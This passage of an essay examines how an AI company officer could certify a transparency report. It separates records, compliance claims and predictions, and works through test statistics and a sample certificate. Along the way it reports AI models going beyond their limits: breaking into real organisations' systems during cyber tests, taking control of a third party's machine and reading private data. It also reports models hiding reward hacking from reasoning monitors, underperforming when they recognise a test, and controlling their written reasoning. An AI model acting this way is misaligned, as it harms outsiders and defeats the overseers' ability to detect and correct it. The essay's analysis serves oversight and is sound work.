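A more serious failure appeared in one of Anthropic's later risk reports. The company runs filters, called classifiers, meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the classifiers did not run on any traffic through the platforms where contractors rate the models' answers. The gap lasted from May 2025, when Anthropic first released models with these safeguards, until April 2026. About 50,000 people had access and generated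 around 133 million exchanges.

Anthropic published its first Risk Report in February 2026, in the middle of this period. If its chief executive had certified then that, to the best of his knowledge, the filters covered every use of the models, he could have signed in good faith and the statement would still have been false. A sub-certification might have exposed the gap if the company had asked the right person a narrow enough question. Whoever ran the contractor platforms could have checked whether the filters were on, while the head of the filter team may have thought only about the public products.

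Anthropic's policy requires each Risk Report to cover noteworthy cases in which the company's safeguards departed from what the previous report described. This disclosure is a point in favour of Anthropic's system. It is somewhat like New York's acknowledgement of noncompliance, except that no officer signs it and no regulator receives it under the policy.

Employees can also expose failures. Anthropic's staff can report possible violations anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer or to an executive who does not report to that officer. If the complaint is about the officer, at least one recipient must be a board member. The company also promises to share the unredacted Risk Report with at least 200 employees, which makes it much more likely that a reader will recognise a false statement. These protections are sensible, but they don't include the financial reward that brought many defence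 contractors' false scores to light.

### Outside reviewers and their terms

Some companies have invited outsiders to check their reports, although no law required it. The fullest example is the work of METR, a non-profit that studies what AI models can do and whether they might act against their developers' wishes.

In February 2026 Anthropic published a report on the risk that its model Claude Opus 4.6 would sabotage the work people gave it. Anthropic had promised such a report for every model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, because it was finding it harder to rule out that its models were close to automating AI research. METR reviewed two versions of the report. According to PulseAugur, a news aggregator that uses a language model to write its summaries, METR agreed the risk was low but wanted deeper analysis. METR was concerned that the model might behave better when it recognised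 a test, and that Anthropic could have missed some bad behaviour.

METR also examined the part of Anthropic's February Risk Report on automated research. METR (2026) lists what it received besides the public text:

- five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version
- a draft of Anthropic's own internal review
- answers to more than two dozen questions

METR tries to indicate where its conclusions depend on evidence that the public cannot see. It had much better access than a reader gets, but it was still judging a case that Anthropic had put together. A reviewer in that position can find a weak argument fairly easily but could miss a test that the company ran and never mentioned.

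For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and those models' raw written reasoning. METR ran its own evaluations and wrote a private report for each company.

The companies could then decide which non-public evidence METR was allowed to publish, but they had no editorial control, according to Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, which reproduces METR's posts. In principle, a company could let METR publish a reassuring conclusion while withholding embarrassing evidence against it. To address this, METR stated in the report that no redacted information had been important to its conclusions, except where it noted otherwise. This statement is very close to a certification, but it comes from an organisation that did not build the models.

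Anthropic has since written terms for future reviews into its policy. The reviewing organisation must not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and its reviewers must not have close personal relationships with anyone there. Anthropic also wants reviewers whose income does not depend entirely on AI companies continuing to hire them. It selects the reviewer, but since April 2026 the Trust has had to approve the choice. Judging by the Gujarat trial, the Trust's role is an improvement, though a smaller one than random assignment would be.

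The reviewer would see almost everything, because Anthropic may withhold only what it must to obey the law or protect its legal rights. The reviewer must keep confidential information secret but may otherwise publish any criticism, including criticism of Anthropic's redactions. Anthropic must also disclose that each redaction exists and will try to give a brief reason for it.

However, a full review is compulsory only if two conditions are met. Anthropic must consider the model covered by the report capable of automating AI research, and at least one of the chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board or the Trust must think the redactions are so extensive that an outsider could not properly judge the report's conclusions. The Trust can also request a review at any other time.

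The review may arrive too late to help the people approving the report. The two executives normally approve the report before the board and the Trust receive it. The reviewer gets it within a week of that and then has 30 days to comment. The executives usually have some informal outside feedback before they decide, but not the full review. Anthropic hopes eventually to have the review finished before the board sees the report. An officer who had to sign the report personally would have a strong reason to want the review even earlier.

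Anthropic has also promised that, about once a year, an outside firm will check whether the company followed its policy's main procedures. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) argues for such reviews. It cites research from other fields which found that people work more carefully when they expect an audit, and that employees sometimes tell auditors about problems they have kept from senior managers. Such disclosures could be very useful to a signing officer, who is often one of those managers.

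Employees might censor themselves when a reviewer is in the room, and reviewers can leak what they learn. Homewood and colleagues cite a count of 247 security incidents that outside firms caused at public companies between 2000 and 2020. They think companies can reduce the risk by recording which files reviewers open and limiting what each reviewer can see.

They also set out how much a company could publish, from a bare acknowledgement that a review took place to a summary of its findings. The public would learn almost nothing from the acknowledgement alone, since a company that failed its review could truthfully publish the same one as a company that passed. Anthropic's policy does not commit it to publishing the result at all.

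Like much of Zuckerberg's privacy certificate, the yearly review will cover procedure and not whether the company's judgements were right.

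## Which claims about an AI system an officer can certify

An officer who signs a transparency report, like a reviewer, can confirm that the company followed its procedures more easily than that its model is safe. She can check statements about what the company did against its files, so she can certify them outright. The report also predicts what will happen once millions of people use the model, and she can honestly vouch for those predictions only by explaining how the company reached them.

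### Eight sentences from a transparency report

Suppose Dana Reyes, Northfield's fictional technology chief, finds three kinds of claims in the draft report on Northfield 4. A record states what happened, a compliance claim states that the company followed a rule, and a prediction states what the model will do or what harm will follow.

| Sentence | Kind of claim | What Reyes would need before signing |
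|---|---|---|
| "We ran 3,000 trials of our biological-weapons evaluation on the version we are releasing." | Record | The test logs, and proof that the tested version is the released one |
| "The model gave prohibited help in none of them." | Record | The model's answers, and a second person's grading of a sample |
| "An outside laboratory repeated the evaluation and got the same result." | Record | The laboratory's own report, dated after its last test |
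| "Our misuse filters ran on all traffic to the model." | Record | A list of every route to the model, and logs from each |
| "We ran every evaluation that our safety framework requires." | Compliance | The version of the framework in force, with a finished test for each requirement |
| "We reported every serious incident that the law requires us to report." | Compliance | The incident log, an account of how staff searched for incidents, and legal advice on borderline cases |
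| "The model cannot give a novice significant help with a biological weapon." | Prediction | Evidence about every prompt, tool and user, which nobody can collect |
| "The model does not pose a severe risk." | Prediction | The same, plus evidence about what attackers will try and how well the safeguards will hold |

Both predictions are easy to miss because they are in the present tense. "The model cannot give a novice significant help" covers prompts that nobody has written yet, even though it sounds like a test result. The closest statement Reyes could certify is that none of the 3,000 answers gave prohibited help.

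Records that contain "all" or "every" are also harder to certify than they look, because one counterexample makes them false. Anthropic's filters worked on its public products but not on the platforms its contractors used. Reyes could inspect perfect logs from every route on her list and still be wrong because the list was missing one.

A claim of compliance is vague if the rule is vague. If Northfield's framework requires "appropriate" testing, Reyes has to decide what testing was appropriate, which depends partly on how dangerous she predicts the model will be.

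### Why other certificates mostly avoid predictions

A finance chief certifies that the accounts fairly present the company's condition at the end of the year, and a power plant's representative certifies how much the plant emitted. Both statements cover events that are over when the officer signs and that have left invoices, bank statements or instrument readings an investigator can compare with the report. Neither officer certifies a prediction, such as whether the company will still be solvent a year later or how much harm the emissions will do.

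Some certificates do cover a company's future conduct. For example, a defence contractor's official affirms that the company "will maintain" its security measures. Reyes could similarly promise to keep Northfield's filters switched on, but she cannot control what a determined stranger will type into the model.

American securities law also treats forecasts differently from reports of past events. In private lawsuits, it protects many forecasts if the company identifies them as forecasts and adds meaningful warnings. A transparency report that mixes test results and predictions in the same paragraph makes that distinction hard to draw.

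### What 3,000 clean trials can show

Suppose each trial has the same probability p of a failure, independently of the others. The chance of seeing no failures in 3,000 trials is (1 − p)^3000. To find the highest failure rate that is consistent with a clean result at 95% confidence, set this chance to 5%:

**(1 − p)^3000 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 0.1%**

A quick approximation is 3 divided by the number of trials. If people send the model 10 million requests a day like those in the test, a failure rate of 0.1% means 10,000 failures a day. The true rate may be far lower, even zero, but 3,000 trials can't show that. To rule out more than one failure a day with the same confidence, Northfield would need about 30 million clean trials.

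The limit is much weaker if the trials are not independent. Suppose the testers wrote 100 prompts and ran each one 30 times. If the result depends almost entirely on the prompt, Northfield effectively has 100 trials, and the limit rises to about 3%, or 300,000 failures a day. But most people don't ask about biological weapons. If only one request in 1,000 resembles those in the test, the 0.1% limit applies to 10,000 requests a day, which means at most about ten failures a day.

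Reyes also needs to know how many times her staff ran the evaluation. A model that fails 0.1% of the time has about a 5% chance of getting through 3,000 trials without a failure. If the staff ran 20 sets of 3,000 trials, the chance that at least one set had no failures is 64%. Northfield could publish only that set, and the sentence "no failures in 3,000 trials" would be true but almost useless as evidence of how often the model fails.

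Some real failures are rarer still. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had reached the open internet during cybersecurity tests and broken into real organisations' systems. According to TechSpot's *Anthropic admits Claude isn't "perfectly aligned" after AI models went rogue*, the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents involving six runs, or about one run in 23,500. At that rate, a developer that ran 3,000 trials would have an 88% chance of seeing no such failure.

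But the rate depends heavily on the test conditions. The UK's AI Security Institute separately tested Claude Mythos 5 with internet access deliberately switched on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs (21%), the model went beyond the scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations. The comparison is rough because the two figures cover different tasks and partly different models. Still, a model without internet access can't attack anyone online, even if it would do so with access. An officer who certifies a failure rate therefore also has to certify the conditions under which it was measured.

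### Models that behave differently under test

Volkswagen's engineers had to write software to detect an emissions test, but an AI model may learn to tell a test from ordinary use without anyone intending it. Developers and outside reviewers both treated this as a practical problem in 2026. For example, the assessment of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a section on "evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance". Evaluation awareness means that a model recognises a test, and deliberate underperformance means that it intentionally does worse than it could.

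More trials do not solve this, because if Northfield 4 behaves well whenever it recognises a test, 30 million clean trials may show only that it is good at recognising tests.

Reyes also cannot correct for the problem by assuming that the model will always behave worse in real use, because a model may behave worse when it mistakes the real world for a test than when it recognizes that its actions have consequences. *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (Muncaster, 2026) describes a January 2026 test in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable. The model tried eight times to give up, but a fault in the test software kept it running. It then found a real third party's machine, stated its belief that the machine was part of the exercise, and used a password it found there to gain control of the system. It also read one person's private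 information.

The best evidence would be a comparison between the model's behaviour in tests and its behaviour in ordinary use. Northfield can collect some of this evidence from internal use, but most of it will exist only after the release. Reyes will therefore have less evidence for her first certificate than for one she signs three months later.

### Abilities that the tests miss

A capability test shows the least a model can do, because someone with better instructions, extra tools or more computing time may get more out of it. Anthropic admitted in 2024 that some of its tests had left out basic techniques for getting a model's best performance. Reyes can certify which techniques her testers used and how long they spent on them, but not that nobody will find a better one.

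Sometimes the right test does not exist yet. In *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, Cheng (2026) points out that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro can control what it writes in its reasoning better than any current model can. Developers read a model's reasoning to catch bad behaviour, and a model that can control this text could more easily hide bad behaviour. According to Cheng, nobody knew about the ability when the model came out because the benchmark that measures it did not exist. Even if Google had published a complete and accurate list of its tests at the time, readers would have learned nothing about this ability.

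### Changing models and unsettled standards

A company's 2025 accounts cover a fixed period, but Northfield may change its model or filters the week after Reyes signs. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, warn that an auditor's accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, because developers change their models and software and users change what they do. They recommend that findings include explicit assumptions and lapse automatically when an important one no longer holds. The same rule would suit an officer's certificate.

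Reyes also has no agreed standard for how much testing is enough. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Newsom requested around the time he vetoed SB 1047, said that AI lacked a "rigorous science" of evaluation. The field has moved quickly since then, but Brundage and colleagues still described standards for outside assessment as "nascent" in January 2026. In November 2026, Ziosi and colleagues wrote that California still needed to strengthen its system for evaluating models.

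Incident reporting has the same gap. In September 2026, independent researchers reported that AI agents identifying themselves as OpenAI's had left about 18,000 posts on a German wiki, sharing answers to a research task. OpenAI confirmed the incident. Muncaster quotes its admission that AI developers "do not yet have a clear standard" for reporting misaligned behaviour that does not look like an ordinary security breach. The company promised a framework for such reports within weeks.

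If Northfield's agents did something similar, Reyes might truthfully certify that the company had reported every serious incident, because Northfield itself had decided that a few thousand posts on a wiki were not serious. She might also sign without knowing about the posts, since they wouldn't be in the log if nobody had noticed them.

### Evidence that misleads the officer

Reyes could make no predictions and still mislead readers if her staff's evidence were unreliable. Developers often monitor a model by reading the reasoning it writes before it answers. One thing they look for is reward hacking, in which the model takes a shortcut that earns a good score without properly doing the task.

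*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes what happened when Google accidentally penalized a model's written reasoning for such shortcuts. The model wrote about shortcuts less often but did not take fewer of them. According to a passage from Google's safety report quoted by Cheng, words related to hacking became 61% less frequent over the training run, while signs of hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

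An officer who measured hacking by counting those words would have certified a large improvement while the problem got worse. Google also examined a comparable run made after it hid the reasoning from the penalty, and the model's mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the change, but the run was small and was not part of any model Google released, so the effect on a full-sized model could differ.

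Reyes should therefore ask the training team whether any part of training rewarded or penalised the content of the model's reasoning before she relies on it. The team that reads the reasoning may not know.

An officer should certify the method of a search as well as its result, as Anthropic's search for cybersecurity incidents shows. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company used an AI agent to search about 141,000 transcripts for its July disclosure because it wanted to publish quickly. The search missed a set of transcripts in which the model also had internet access. Staff noticed them in August while preparing files for METR, the outside reviewer, and found another incident, from January, among them. In July, an officer could have accurately certified that the search had found three incidents, but not that only three had occurred.

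The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts it flagged, just under 2% of the total. This search found the same four incidents and no others of "similar or worse severity". It was far more thorough than the earlier search, but Claude would not have seen any incident that the first scan missed, and milder incidents may have gone unreported. Stan (2026), in *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, notes that all four tests came from the same outside partner. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had given them access. An officer certifying that tests took place in isolation should ask for the network logs, since a partner's assurance could be as unreliable as the one Carlos Abarca passed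 on to TSB's board.

Warnings in earlier reports did not prevent the incidents either. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to a failure of operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The company had already described both faults in documents published with earlier models. An officer could properly have certified those descriptions, but readers still would not have learned from them what would happen when a model with these faults reached the internet by mistake.

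Reyes may also be relying on a summary that no person wrote. Suppose an AI system grades 200 of Northfield's trials and reports that the model refused every dangerous request, when in fact the model partly answered six. Reyes would not see the error from the report alone, so she should check some of the original transcripts before she certifies the report.

A sub-certification from an AI system would not help much, because a court can't fine the system and it has no career to lose. The engineer who used the system should sign instead, after comparing its summary with the original results.

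### What bank officers do about loan losses

Officers do already certify some predictions. American banks have to estimate how much they will lose on a loan over its life, and the estimate becomes part of the accounts that the chief executive and finance chief sign. Suppose a bank makes 10,000 loans of $10,000 each. It expects 2% of borrowers to default and expects to lose 60% of the money on each bad loan:

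**expected loss = 10,000 × 2% × $10,000 × 60% = $1.2 million**

If a recession pushes defaults to 5%, the bank loses $3 million. Its 2% estimate was much too low, but the officers' certificate was not false if the bank had used a reasonable method, disclosed it properly and had no good reason to expect the recession. The certificate would have been false if staff had told the officers that defaults were already heading for 5% and the officers had kept the 2% figure anyway.

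An officer can sometimes sign for an uncertain judgement. Reyes could certify that Northfield used a reasonable method to assess the model's risk, disclosed its main assumptions and left out no contrary evidence she knew of.

The comparison is less reassuring about accuracy, though. Banks have records of millions of past loans, follow accounting standards, and find out within a few years whether their estimates were right. Nobody has similar records of catastrophes caused by AI. Suppose Northfield estimates a 1 in 10,000 chance that its model will cause one, and the true chance is 1 in 100. The estimate is 100 times too low, but there is still a 99% chance that the model won't cause a catastrophe, so Northfield could use the same bad method for years without anyone finding out.

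Loan losses are a better precedent for things that happen often, such as attempts to get past a filter. Northfield could forecast how many attempts will succeed over the next three months and publish the actual number afterwards. An inaccurate forecast would be a reason to doubt the company, although an accurate one would not prove that it is right about catastrophes.

### A certificate for Northfield 4

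The following certificate treats records, compliance and predictions separately.

> I, Dana Reyes, am chief technology officer of Northfield AI. This certificate covers Northfield 4 with the tools and safeguards listed in Annex A. Annex B lists every severe-risk evaluation that Northfield started on this version, including any it abandoned, with the conditions, the number of independent trials, the number of failures and the highest failure rate consistent with the result. Northfield followed version 3 of its safety framework, except as described in Annex C. Northfield judges the remaining risk to be acceptable. Annex D gives our method, our assumptions and the strongest objection from our staff. After reasonable inquiry, I believe the method is sound and I know of no omitted fact that would change the judgement, but I do not certify that the judgement is correct. Over the next 90 days, we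 expect less than 1% of an outside tester's attempts to bypass our biological-weapons filters to succeed, and we will publish the result. I read Annexes A to D and 60 original test transcripts chosen at random. Annex E names everyone I relied on and identifies any evidence that an AI system produced or graded. This certificate expires after 90 days, or earlier if Northfield makes a significant change to anything in Annex A or learns that an assumption in Annex D is false.

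Item 5 adapts SB 1047's requirement that the officer describe her own review. Item 4 relies on an outside tester because Northfield could otherwise meet its forecast by searching less thoroughly for successful attacks.

The certificate deals fairly well with the limits of finite testing, though failures too rare to appear in the tests still go undetected. Under item 1, Northfield has to print "up to 0.1%" next to "no failures in 3,000 trials", and it can't report one clean set of trials while leaving out 19 failed ones.

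It is less useful for a model that behaves differently when tested. Annex D would have to state the assumption that Northfield 4 behaves the same way in ordinary use, and explain how staff checked this. If Reyes knew that a third of the transcripts contained remarks by the model that it was probably being tested, and she left this out, item 3 would be false. If the model detected the tests but the transcripts showed no sign of it, she could sign a false statement in good faith.

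The certificate limits how long an outdated judgement lasts, though it can't reveal abilities that the testers missed. Suppose a stranger uses a new tool a month later to get dangerous instructions from the model. Reyes did not lie, because Annex B listed the tools her staff had used. But an assumption behind the judgement has now failed, so the certificate expires. Northfield has to reassess the risk before Reyes can sign another, but this process works only if someone tells her about the failure.

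The main difficulty with model updates is defining which ones are significant enough to end the certificate. If every small update counts, the certificate will expire each week and Reyes will start signing renewals without reading them. If the company decides which updates count, it will be tempted to call a major update minor. A workable compromise might be to rerun a short, fixed set of tests after every update and let the certificate expire if the results get noticeably worse.

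Reading 60 transcripts is a reasonable defence against inaccurate AI-written summaries. If the summaries misdescribe 5% of the transcripts, a random sample of 60 has about a 95% chance of including at least one misdescribed transcript that Reyes can catch. If they misdescribe only 0.5%, the chance falls to 26%. She would also have to understand the transcripts, which is a good reason to choose a technology chief rather than a finance chief.

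The certificate deals worst with the lack of a testing standard. A prosecutor would struggle to prove that Reyes did not believe her method was sound when experts disagree about what a sound method is, so she could probably sign after weak testing. Only an outside standard would fix this properly. Publishing the strongest internal objection helps, because readers can see what worried Northfield's own staff, but the company chooses which objection to call the strongest.

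An outside auditor could examine the method but might be unable to confirm that Annex B is complete. Brundage and colleagues divide AI audits into four levels of assurance, and auditors could rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest. They consider the top two levels not yet feasible, for both technical and organisational reasons. But an engineer who ran a test missing from Annex B would know immediately that item 1 was false.
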